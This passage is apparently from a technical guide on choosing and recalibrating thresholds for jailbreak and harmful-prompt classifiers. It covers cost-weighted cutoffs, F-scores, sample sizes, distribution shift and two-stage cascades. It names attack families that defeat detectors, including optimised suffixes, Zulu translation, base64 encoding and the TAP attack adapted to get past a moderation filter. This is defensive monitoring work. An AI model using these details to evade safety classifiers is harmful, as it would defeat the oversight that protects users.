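The cutoff depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the cutoff is 1/21, so the service should flag any input with more than a 4.8% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the cutoff is 0.5%, and if it is 5,000 times as bad, the cutoff is 0.02%.

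An operator can use these cutoffs directly as thresholds only if the scores are calibrated for live traffic. Detector A's scores aren't, as its results on the example traffic show:

| Score | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 400 | 200 | 66.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 300 | 1,798 | 14.3% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 200 | 17,982 | 1.1% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 80 | 79,920 | 0.1% |
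| Below 0.2 | 20 | 899,100 | 0.002% |

With a cutoff of 4.8%, the service should flag the top two groups, so the threshold should be 0.8. An operator who instead used 0.048 as the threshold would get more than the 99,900 false alarms that detector A raises at 0.2.

An operator without calibrated scores can reach the same answer by adding up the weighted errors at each threshold. The table gives the weighted total for one day, with each false alarm counting as 1.

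| Threshold | A miss costs 20 | A miss costs 200 | A miss costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100,300 | 103,900 | 199,900 |
| 0.5 | 21,980 | 39,980 | 519,980 |
| 0.8 | 7,998 | 61,998 | 1,501,998 |
| 0.95 | 12,200 | 120,200 | 3,000,200 |

The best threshold is 0.8 if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, 0.5 if it is as bad as 200, and 0.2 if it is as bad as 5,000. A rough estimate of this ratio is often enough, because among these four thresholds, 0.8 is best for any ratio from about 6 to 90 and 0.5 is best from about 90 to 999. If the ratio is above roughly 45,000, flagging every prompt would be better than using detector A. A service that considered misses that harmful would need a better classifier.

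How the service responds to a flag changes the relative harm of misses and false alarms. Suppose a miss does as much harm as 200 wrongful refusals, which makes 0.5 the best threshold. If the service instead answers flagged requests with a weaker model, and this harms a benign user a tenth as much as a refusal, then a miss does as much harm as 2,000 false alarms and the best threshold drops to 0.2.

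That calculation assumes that the weaker model gives attackers no help. If its answers cause harm r on average, catching an attack prevents only c_FN − r, which replaces c_FN in the formula. If the weaker model's answers did three quarters as much harm as a miss, catching an attack would prevent as much harm as 500 false alarms cause, and the best threshold would go back to 0.5. Anthropic's combination of strict classifiers and a fallback therefore makes sense only if Opus 4.8 is much less useful to attackers than Fable 5.

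The difficult part is estimating how much harm a miss would do. Most missed prompts probably lead to little harm, but a few could lead to a great deal. The harm also doesn't simply add up across misses, because an attacker who finds one prompt that works can reuse it or share it. For Anthropic, the consequences of one reported jailbreak included weeks without its most capable public model. It would have been hard to say beforehand how many false alarms were worth accepting to prevent that.

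### The weighted error for Gemini's probes

Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, used a version of the cost rule to set thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on several datasets:

weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on dataset i and wᵢ is its weight. The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary benign traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on benign security questions, such as a request to explain a well-known data breach.

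They want to almost never flag ordinary prompts, but they accept flagging an occasional security question. They also say that the weights reflect the rarity of "true negatives", but they seem to mean attacks, since true negatives in the usual sense make up most of the traffic.

The weights of 50 and 5 apply to error rates, so a percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a percentage point of misses. In the example traffic, one point of the false-positive rate is 9,990 prompts, while one point of the miss rate is 10. Dividing each weight by its number of prompts shows that a single miss counts about 100 times as much as a single false positive. If 1% of the traffic were harmful, a miss would count about 10 times as much.

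If all of the example's benign traffic counts as ordinary, detector A has a weighted error of 9.3% at a threshold of 0.2, 2.7% at 0.5, 2.9% at 0.8 and 5.5% at 0.95. The best threshold is therefore 0.5, slightly ahead of 0.8. This agrees with the calculation that weighs misses against false alarms, in which 0.5 becomes better than 0.8 once a miss counts as much as about 90 false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues had first given missed attacks a weight of 1, but found that this led to extremely high miss rates. They published results for both weightings, including these for the probe they selected for further experiments:

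| Error | Weight of 1 for misses | Weight of 5 for misses |
|---|---|---|
| False positives on ordinary short prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| False positives on short benign security questions | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Missed attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories | 69.6% | 42.5% |

The threshold may not explain the whole difference, since the weighting also affected the choice among 100 trained copies of the probe. If the rates for ordinary prompts and short attacks hold for the example traffic, the higher weight would catch about 81 more attacks a day and raise about 4,900 more false alarms, or about 60 for each additional attack caught. The two weightings imply that, for this traffic, a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms or as bad as 20, and the extra catches are worth the false alarms only at the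 first ratio.

With the higher weight, the probe flagged benign security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts, the same imbalance that Fable 5's users complained about. The weight of 2 probably did little to limit this imbalance, because the paper lists no benign security questions among its validation data. That weight seems to have affected only how the researchers compared methods on the test data, not where they set the threshold.

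They also tried hard cutoffs on the false-positive rate, which are similar to a budget, but found the results confusing because the metric jumped whenever a probe crossed a cutoff.

### Maximising an F-score

Many papers choose the threshold with the highest F1 or the highest F-beta, a version of F1 that can favour precision or recall:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

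A β of 1 gives F1. Values above 1 put more weight on recall, and values below 1 put more weight on precision.

AlignTree (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) is a probe that makes its decision with a set of small decision trees. For each protected model, Goren and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F-beta on a validation set. They set β to 0.2, which favours precision, to avoid excessive refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the threshold was 0.88.

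An F-score implicitly weighs misses against false positives. F1 counts each correct flag twice in its numerator and every flag once in its denominator, so flagging more inputs raises F1 only if the harmful share of those added inputs is more than half the current F1.

On the example traffic, detector A has an F1 of 50% at a threshold of 0.95. Of the next group of prompts, with scores from 0.8 to 0.95, 14.3% are harmful. This is below 25%, half the current F1, so flagging the group would reduce F1, and 0.95 remains the best threshold. The cost formula gives the same 25% cutoff when a miss is treated as three times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio that few operators of a jailbreak classifier would choose deliberately.

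On the test set where half the prompts are harmful, F1 is instead higher at a threshold of 0.2 than at 0.5. Lowering the threshold raises F1 if the harmful share of the newly flagged prompts is more than half the current F1. Here, 50% of the prompts scoring from 0.2 to 0.5 are harmful, which is just above 46.9%, half the F1 of 93.8% at a threshold of 0.5.

Changing β doesn't remove this dependence on the base rate. With a β of 0.2, detector A's best threshold is 0.8 on the balanced set and 0.95 on the example traffic. With a β of 2, which favours recall, its best threshold on the example traffic is 0.8. An operator using an F-score should therefore recalculate it for the live base rate before comparing thresholds.

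A single F-score can also hide large differences between attacks. When AlignTree protected the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the success rate of malware requests fell from 91% to 4%, but the success rate of a set of prompt injections fell only from 50% to 41%.

### Requiring a minimum recall

An operator can also decide what share of attacks the classifier must catch. For a minimum recall of r, the rule is

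τ = the highest threshold at which recall ≥ r

This threshold produces the fewest false alarms while meeting the requirement. For detector A, a minimum recall of 70% gives a threshold of 0.8, and a minimum of 90% gives 0.5. A minimum of 95% gives a threshold of 0.2, which produces 99,900 false alarms a day, even though the recall at 0.5 is only five percentage points below that minimum.

A minimum recall suits a service that has promised a regulator or its own safety team that it will block a particular kind of attack. Anthropic had a similar aim when it changed Fable 5 in July, accepting more false alarms so that the new classifier would stop one reported technique. But the rule guarantees recall only on the attacks in the calibration set. Attackers can look for other attacks and try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker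 would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

A minimum recall and a false-positive budget can also conflict. No threshold in the table gives Detector A both a recall of at least 90% and a false-positive rate of at most 1%. An operator who needs both has to improve the classifier or add another check.

### How much data a threshold needs

Low false-positive rates are difficult to measure because they involve so few prompts. If the true rate is F, the probability of seeing no false alarms in n independent benign prompts is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, this probability must be at most 5% when F is 0.001:

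0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

To show that the false alarm rate is below about 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms. With one false alarm, the operator needs about 4,700 prompts, and with two, about 6,300. In general, zero false alarms in n prompts shows a rate below about 3/n.

Published results often rest on fewer prompts than this. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested had a false-positive rate of 0.0% on 812 very long benign prompts. With that sample size, the true rate could be as high as 0.37%, or about 3,700 false alarms a day if it applied to all the benign prompts in the example traffic. All the false-positive rates they report for benign multi-turn security conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that they used 61 conversations. If so, the selected probe's rate of 11.5% comes from seven false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly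 be between about 5% and 22%.

Setting a threshold on a small sample is just as unreliable. With 200 benign prompts and a budget of 1%, the operator can allow two false alarms, so the threshold goes at the third-highest score. It therefore depends almost entirely on the few highest-scoring prompts that happen to be in the sample. The true false-positive rate will be above 1% for about two samples in three, and between 0.4% and 3.1% for nine in ten. Using the second-highest score instead lowers the average rate to just under 1%, but the rate from any single sample can still be far from that.

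With 20,000 prompts, a 1% budget allows 200 false alarms, and the true rate will usually be between 0.86% and 1.14%. A budget of 0.1% needs ten times as many prompts for the same relative precision.

The same arithmetic applies to recall, though the required samples are smaller because operators rarely aim for a miss rate as low as 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that recall is above 90% takes 29 attacks without a miss, and showing that it is above 99% takes 299. These numbers assume that the attacks are independent. Three hundred versions of one jailbreak template give little evidence of how the classifier handles another template. Thousands of prompts from a few users aren't independent either.

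Benign samples from live traffic also need checking by hand. In the example traffic, one prompt in a thousand is harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten harmful prompts, and a good classifier would give most of them very high scores. If the operator assumed that the whole sample was benign and set the threshold to allow 0.1% false alarms, or ten prompts, most of those ten could be real attacks, and the threshold would be too high. Reading the few dozen highest-scoring prompts would find most of the harmful ones and take much less time than labelling the whole sample.

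### Why the test set must not choose the threshold

An operator needs separate data for training the classifier, choosing the threshold and measuring the result. The data for choosing the threshold is the calibration set, which many papers call the validation set. If the operator chooses the threshold on the test set, the reported error rates will be too low, because the threshold will partly fit chance features of the test set that new data won't share.

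For example, an operator could set the threshold at the highest score among 200 benign test prompts. The measured false-positive rate on those prompts would be zero for any classifier. On new prompts from the same source, the rate would average 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. In the example traffic, that is almost 5,000 false alarms a day.

Choosing between trained copies of a probe by their error on the test data can make the reported error too low. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design 100 times with different random starting values and kept the copy with the lowest validation error. For one design, that copy had a weighted error of 4.5% on the test data, while the copy with the lowest test error had 2.2%. Choosing on the test data would have roughly halved the reported error without making the probe any better on new prompts.

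The bias is smaller when there is only one parameter to choose and plenty of data. Kramár and colleagues varied thresholds on the test data when they plotted results for a probe combined with a language model, and argued that this was acceptable because they were varying a single parameter. That is reasonable for a curve showing the available tradeoffs, but riskier for a claim about the error rate at one chosen threshold, particularly on a set like the 50 prompts Neves and colleagues used for GuardNet.

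If the operator repeatedly adjusts the threshold to improve results on the test set, the test set in effect becomes a second calibration set, and a fair measurement needs new data. The operator also needs to choose the threshold again after retraining the classifier, since the new version may give the same prompts quite different scores.

For their main results, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using ordinary benign prompts unrelated to coding, while the short ones in the test set were all about coding. A threshold can fail when the traffic changes. A random split of one dataset would have kept the prompts separate but shown only whether the threshold held on more prompts of the same kind.

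## Checking that the threshold holds on real traffic

A threshold keeps its measured error rates only on data that resemble the data the operator used to set it. The false-positive rate changes when benign traffic changes, and recall changes when attackers change their methods. If attacks only become rarer or more common, precision changes but recall and the false-positive rate do not.

The table shows each change applied to detector A at a threshold of 0.8, assuming the detector flags 6% of benign security questions and catches 10% of attacks that use a new method.

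| Change in traffic | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.2% | 25.9% | 2,698 |
| Security questions become 5% of benign prompts | 70% | 0.49% | 12.5% | 5,595 |
| Half of the attacks use the new method | 40% | 0.2% | 16.7% | 2,398 |
| Attacks become ten times rarer | 70% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 2,070 |

Precision falls in all three cases, so the operator can't use that drop to work out what went wrong. The new attack method is the most dangerous of these changes and is hard to notice because it lowers the number of flags by only 11%.

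### Curated prompts and real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether thresholds set on curated prompts hold for real users. They compared five detectors, four of which use the internals of the protected model. MTK compares a prompt's representation at each layer with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect analyses hidden states, and a linear probe applies logistic regression to the activations of one layer. The fifth detector is a perplexity rule that uses only the text. They tested each detector with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna), for a total of 20 combinations.

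For each combination, the researchers used the quantile rule to set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then measured the false-positive rate on 500 benign prompts from each of two collections of real user prompts, ToxicChat and WildChat. The rate was above 5% on both collections in 19 of the 20 combinations. MTK's rate on ToxicChat was 11.6% with Llama 3, 23.6% with Llama 2 and 27.2% with Mistral. In the example traffic, a rate of 23.6% would mean about 236,000 false alarms a day instead of the 50,000 the operator had planned for. Only HiddenDetect with Mistral stayed within the 5% limit, and it caught only 3.7% of attacks at that threshold.

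Chance explains little of this gap. With 200 calibration prompts, bad luck could push the true false-positive rate to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates on ToxicChat were higher. MTK also had a lower false-positive rate when its threshold came from an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts. Part of the gap for MTK and the linear probe may come from their reference data, which include Dolly prompts and so make other Dolly prompts look especially safe. But that explanation doesn't apply to GradSafe and the perplexity rule, which also exceeded the budget with all four models.

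Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly. An operator with no traffic yet would therefore do better to set an initial threshold on public chat logs than on curated instructions.

Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but usually reduced recall. With Llama 2, the linear probe's false-positive rate fell from 19.8% to 4.0%, and its average recall over twelve attack families fell from 95.4% to 70.5%. The higher recall had depended on a false-positive rate about four times the budget.

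### Attack families missed after recalibration

Average recall hides large differences between attacks. These are some of MTK's worst results after recalibration to a 5% false-positive rate:

| Protected model | Attack family | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Requests translated into Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 | SAA (a template with an optimised suffix) | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN (templates evolved by a search program) | 0.925 | 10.8% |
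| Mistral | DrAttack (requests split into parts) | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| Vicuna | Requests translated into Zulu | 0.866 | 10.8% |

Other internal detectors had the same problem as MTK. In 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model, Tehabsim and colleagues found at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a recall below 20%. Tightening the budget to 1% lowered recall much further. MTK with Llama 3 had an average AUROC of 0.962 but caught only 17.4% of attacks on average, and the best average recall for any internal detector was 41.6%.

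The suffix in SAA prompts hides the attack from MTK. On 850 different harmful requests in the SAA template, MTK with Llama 3 caught 0.7% with the suffix and 96.9% without it. The perplexity rule did badly on most families, but it caught every prompt in the original SAA set with three of the four models, even at a 1% false-alarm budget. Running it alongside MTK would catch the SAA prompts that MTK misses, but the two detectors' false alarms would have to fit within one budget.

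Low recall can also mean that the detector fails to rank attacks above benign prompts. HiddenDetect with Llama 3 had an AUROC of 0.09 on SAA, so benign prompts usually scored higher than the attacks. Lowering the threshold enough to catch most of these attacks would flag nearly all benign traffic.

Another possible fix is to add examples of the missed attack to the detector's reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts shaped like SAA attacks and then recalibrated the threshold. With Llama 3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the same change lowered recall on SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and average recall on the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who adds examples of one attack therefore has to measure recall on all the other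 families again.

All of these attacks were already public, and none targeted the detectors. Attackers who can see which prompts a service blocks will probably do better. Xin and colleagues tested this with TAP, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite prompts. They changed TAP's goal so that the reply also had to get past OpenAI's moderation filter. With the filter in place, TAP's success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without the filter. The attack needed 3.4 rounds on average, up from 2.0. This was a small test of one attack on one filter, but it suggests that recall measured on published attacks before launch is optimistic.

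### Very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of their Gemini probes on short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. They made these by surrounding short coding requests or short cyberattack requests with whole code repositories. The results for short and long prompts were very different:

| Probe | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
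|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaging over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

The first and third probes fail in opposite ways because they combine token scores differently. The linear probe averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose each token of an attack scores 10 and each token of ordinary code scores −2. A 200-token attack alone averages 10, but if it is placed inside 900,000 tokens of code, the whole input averages −1.997, almost the same as the code alone.

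The MultiMax probe has several heads, or scoring components, and each takes the highest score it gives to any token. An attack therefore can't be diluted, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each benign token had an independent probability q of pushing the score over the threshold, a prompt of n tokens would raise a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When q is one in a million, this probability is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Real tokens aren't independent, but the probability still rises with prompt length.

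A new threshold might fix the MultiMax probe if long attacks still score higher than long benign prompts, but we can't tell whether they do from error rates at one threshold. A new threshold would probably do little for the linear probe, because the attack hardly changes the average score. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so one odd token matters less and a short attack still raises the score. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, at 22 times the training cost.

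Prompted language models can also fail on long prompts, even though they have no threshold to set incorrectly. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones. An operator should measure error rates separately for short and long prompts for any classifier, because very long prompts may be such a small share of traffic that a failure on them barely affects the overall figures.

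### Frozen thresholds on new kinds of prompt

Subject matter can shift the false-positive rate as much as length does. In the comparison by Xin and colleagues, the first Prompt Guard flagged every topic-matched benign prompt. The other filters' false-positive rates on those prompts ranged from 5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 6% for Llama Guard to 12% for GradSafe and 14% for OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model. One falsely flagged prompt asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved in recent decades.

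These rates are much higher than a service would see on ordinary traffic, where few prompts are about bombs, but they still affect the total number of false alarms. If 2% of the benign prompts in the example traffic were like these, a filter with a 6% false-positive rate on them would raise about 1,200 false alarms a day from those prompts alone.

The best classifier can also change with the data. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared detectors on several test sets. Fine-tuned language models did best on two of them, but a simple model based on word frequencies was surprisingly competitive on a set whose benign prompts contained suspicious wording. An operator should therefore compare classifiers on live traffic before choosing one and setting its threshold.

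In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a harmfulness score on attention patterns inside Llama 3.1, using 2,000 prompts from the public dataset BeaverTails, and fixed the threshold at 0.5. On other BeaverTails prompts, the score had an AUROC of 0.985 and an F1 of 0.925. On WildJailbreak, a dataset of jailbreak prompts and similar-looking harmless ones, AUROC fell to 0.850 and F1 to 0.559. Choosing a new threshold with some labelled WildJailbreak prompts raised F1 to 0.664.

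F1 fell partly because the datasets had different mixes of harmful and benign prompts. When Luo and colleagues weighted both datasets to be half harmful, a threshold chosen on BeaverTails gave one detector an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, close to the 0.796 from the best possible threshold. Two other detectors still had larger gaps after the same correction.

A threshold based only on benign prompts did worse. Its false-positive rate held steady on new BeaverTails prompts, but on WildJailbreak it caught 3% of harmful prompts, while the best threshold caught 25%. It was probably too high for the WildJailbreak prompts. Shifts in benign traffic can therefore lower recall as well as cause false alarms.

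### Recall on attacks that succeed

Even an accurate recall figure can overstate how much harm a classifier prevents, because some of the attacks it catches may have failed anyway. Luo and colleagues put 100 harmful requests inside jailbreak templates and ran them on Llama 3.1. Llama Guard 3 classified 27 of the attempts as successful. The harmfulness score tended to be lower for these than for the 73 failures (AUROC 0.220 for telling successes from failures).

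The threshold was meant to give a 5% false-positive rate, and the measured rate was 5.7%. At this threshold, the classifier caught 31 of the 73 failed attacks and 4 of the 27 successful ones, so its recall was 35% on all 100 harmful prompts but only 15% on successful attacks. It still blocked about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have at the same measured false-positive rate.

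To explain the reversed ranking, the researchers hypothesize that the jailbreaks that best hide harmful intent from the protected model also hide it from a score computed from the model's internals. With only 27 successes, the exact figures are uncertain, but the ranking was also reversed in several tests with other attacks, and no test showed a clear ranking in the right direction. Llama Guard, which doesn't use the protected model's internals, ranked successes and failures about equally.

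Recall on all harmful prompts overstates a classifier's usefulness if most of the attacks it misses get real help from the protected model. An operator can check this by running the missed attacks on that model and counting how many succeed.

### Rescaling the scores

Operators sometimes try to repair a classifier by recalibrating its scores as probabilities. Two common methods change the classifier's raw score z before it goes through the function σ:

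temperature scaling: p = σ(z / T)

Platt scaling: p = σ(az + b)

The operator fits T for temperature scaling, or a and b for Platt scaling, on labelled examples. A T above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. Platt scaling can also shift all the scores up or down.

As long as T and a are positive, rescaling doesn't change how inputs rank by score, so the ROC curve and AUROC stay the same. If a classifier can't reach 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, rescaling won't change that.

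Rescaling scores can change which inputs the service flags if the operator leaves the threshold alone. A raw score of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 without temperature scaling and 0.73 with a temperature of 4. A service with a threshold of 0.9 would flag that input before scaling and allow it afterwards. To keep the same decisions, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.63. A threshold of 0.5 needs no change under temperature scaling, because a raw score of zero gives 0.5 at any temperature.

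*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested temperature scaling on six general-purpose language models acting as moderators, using about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. All six models were overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Temperature scaling cut their calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence in its verdicts and the share of them that are right) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts.

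A classifier can have a low calibration error and still miss much of the harmful content. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest calibration errors of the six models, yet it missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest calibration error and flagged 85% of benign items. Hu concludes that only a different model can change such a pattern of errors. That holds for the models' own verdicts, which correspond to a threshold of 0.5, but moving the threshold would also change the pattern, though only along the same model's ROC curve.

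Models built for moderation had similar problems. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine of them on twelve benchmarks and, according to Hu, found overconfidence. The four guard models in *Safety-Flag* were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models and raised fewer false alarms. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

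A correction fitted on one dataset can also worsen calibration on another. Luo and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on BeaverTails, which cut calibration error on that dataset from 0.045 to 0.009. It also raised F1 on WildJailbreak from 0.559 to 0.667 with the decision point still at 0.5, because the shift b in effect moved the threshold. But on prompts translated out of English and back, where the original scores were already well calibrated, the same correction raised calibration error from 0.041 to 0.171.

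Rescaling did not help with encoded prompts, because the scores no longer contained useful information about harm. When the researchers encoded both harmful and benign prompts in base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, AUROC fell to 0.51, barely better than chance.

A change in base rate is easier to correct if the harmful and benign prompts themselves haven't changed. For scores calibrated on a half-harmful set, the operator adds ln(π / (1 − π)) to the raw score, where π is the live base rate. In the example traffic, this subtracts 6.9 from every raw score, which turns a probability of 0.8 into the 0.4% worked out earlier. The corrected scores can be used in the cost formula, but the classifier still ranks prompts as before.

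### Harmful prompts in "benign" traffic

Attacks hidden in a supposedly benign sample push the threshold too high, and the size of the bias depends on how common they are. If a share h of the sample is harmful, its flag rate is

measured rate = (1 − h)F + hR

where F is the true false-positive rate and R is the recall.

The share of traffic flagged seriously overestimates the false-positive rate when that rate is close to the base rate or below it. At a threshold of 0.95, detector A flags 0.06% of the example traffic, three times its true false-positive rate of 0.02%. At 0.5, it flags 2.09%, close to its true false-positive rate of 2%.

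Attacks mislabeled as benign are unlikely to explain why thresholds from Dolly failed on real users' prompts. GradSafe with Mistral flagged 28.6% of the WildChat prompts labeled benign. If its true false-positive rate were 5%, about a quarter of those prompts would have to be harmful, even if GradSafe caught every harmful one. WildChat's benign labels come from an automatic process, so some are probably wrong. Tehabsim and colleagues removed prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak and the results hardly changed, although this filter would miss harmful requests written in plain language.

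Cleaning the sample automatically can create the opposite bias. If the operator deletes every prompt that the classifier flags, the measured false-positive rate will be zero. Cleaning with a different classifier is safer, but it will delete some harmless prompts that look suspicious, which are the ones most likely to cause false alarms. A manual check avoids this if it removes only the harmful prompts.

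### A procedure for recalibration

1. Run the classifier silently on live traffic. It scores every prompt, but the service doesn't act on the scores, and any existing safeguards stay on. The trial should last long enough to include weekends and all the main languages and products. It can't show how users or attackers will react once the service starts to refuse prompts.

2. Set the threshold on this traffic after people have checked the highest-scoring prompts. Measure the false-positive rate on prompts from a later period, both overall and separately for groups such as security questions, long prompts and prompts in each major language. Using a later period also shows how far the traffic drifts.

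3. Report recall for each attack family, using a separate set of labelled attacks. Live traffic has too few attacks for this. At a threshold of 0.8, a random sample of 10,000 prompts that detector A allows would contain about three. The report should also give the number of prompts in each family. One family in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues had only 19 prompts, and MTK with Llama 2 caught 14 of them, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 88%. If a family uses encoding or translation, the test needs benign prompts with the same treatment. Luo and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89 when they encoded only the harmful prompts, but the score was mostly detecting the encoding.

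4. Watch the flag rate after launch. If detector A's rate at a threshold of 0.8 doubled from 0.27% to 0.54%, the likely causes would be a change in benign traffic or a wave of attacks, and reading a sample of the flags would show which. A steady flag rate says little about recall. If the detector stopped catching attacks altogether, the rate would only fall to 0.20%, and at a threshold of 0.5 it would go from 2.09% to 2.00%. The operator should therefore rerun the labelled attacks regularly and add new ones as they appear.

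5. Repeat the process whenever the classifier or the protected model changes. This matters most for probes and other detectors that use the model's internals. After recalibration, MTK caught every SAA attack with Mistral and 0.2% of them with Llama 3. A separate classifier that reads only prompts will give them the same scores when the protected model changes, but an exchange classifier will have different replies to judge.

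## What a cheap filter before an expensive check does to detection and cost

Detector A can't achieve high recall without many false alarms, so suppose the operator also has detector B, also invented, with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On the example traffic, B would catch 950 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and raise 999 false alarms, for a precision of 49%. But B costs 100 times as much per prompt as A. A cascade runs A on every prompt and B only on the prompts that A selects. This can cost almost nine tenths less than running B on every prompt, but it also changes how many attacks get through and how many benign prompts the service blocks.

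### Viola and Jones's face detector

The idea goes back at least to the face detector in Viola and Jones (2001), *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, which searched photographs by testing small windows at every position and at many sizes. Almost no windows contain a face. One test set had 507 faces in 75 million windows, a base rate of about one in 148,000, so a classifier that examined every window closely would spend nearly all its time on background.

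The first stage of Viola and Jones's face detector computed only two features of each window, one of which compares the brightness of the eyes with that of the upper cheeks. They lowered its threshold until it kept every face in their validation set, and it still rejected 60% of the windows without faces. The remaining windows went on to a slightly more complex classifier, and so on through 38 stages, any of which could reject a window. The full cascade had more than 6,000 features but computed only ten per window on average.

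The journal version, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), compared a single 200-feature classifier with a cascade of ten 20-feature classifiers. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was almost ten times as fast. Rowley and colleagues had earlier used a fast neural network to pick out regions for a slower, more accurate one, a design closer to the two-stage cascades in jailbreak detection.

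### Three ways to combine two stages

The simplest cascade blocks an input only if both stages flag it. The first stage scores each input, and the service allows any that score at or below the threshold without running the second stage. The second stage makes the final decision on the rest. Cunningham and colleagues used this layout in one of their systems. They point out that a false alarm in the first stage leads to another check rather than a refusal, so the first stage can flag far more traffic than a classifier working alone could.

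An escalation band uses two thresholds on the first stage's score s:

- If s ≤ τ₁, the service allows the input.
- If τ₁ < s < τ₂, the second stage decides.
- If s ≥ τ₂, the service blocks the input without a second check.

Kramár and colleagues used a band of scores to combine a probe with a prompted Gemini model. They first tried a symmetric band around the probe's usual threshold t, from t − δ to t + δ, and increased δ to escalate more prompts to Gemini. They then let the two thresholds vary separately. This is more flexible because prompts scoring just below t may need a second check much more often than those scoring just above it, or the reverse.

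The third layout escalates every input above a threshold and then averages the two stages' raw scores:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the raw scores from a probe and a language-model classifier. Suppose the weights are equal and the service blocks an input when the average is above zero. If the first stage gives an input a score of 3 and the second gives it −1, the average is 1 and the service blocks it, although the second stage alone would have allowed it. If the scores are −1 and 0.6, the average is −0.2 and the service allows an input that the second stage alone would have blocked.

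Averaging needs a graded score from the second stage, whereas the other two layouts work with a yes-or-no verdict. The two stages' scores also have to be on similar scales. If the second stage's raw scores were typically ten times as large as the first's, the second stage would decide almost every case.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a probe to detect conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. The probe was not looking for jailbreaks. They ranked the conversations by probe score, sent the share closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. The other conversations kept the probe's score. The team used the median because the probe was too poorly calibrated for a score of 0.5 to mark the uncertain cases.

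Placing the band around the median worked on test sets in which half the conversations were high-stakes. It would work badly on the example traffic, because Detector A scores only about 10% of prompts above 0.2. The prompts around the median therefore all score below 0.2, and almost all of them are harmless. When attacks are rare, an operator has to place the band near the top of the ranking.

### What a cascade costs

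Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of running each stage on one input, and e the escalation rate, the share of inputs that the first stage passes to the second. Every input costs c₁, and a share e of them costs another c₂:

cost per input = c₁ + e × c₂

For a cascade with a single escalation threshold, the escalation rate follows from the first stage's recall R₁, its false-positive rate F₁ and the base rate π:

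e = πR₁ + (1 − π)F₁

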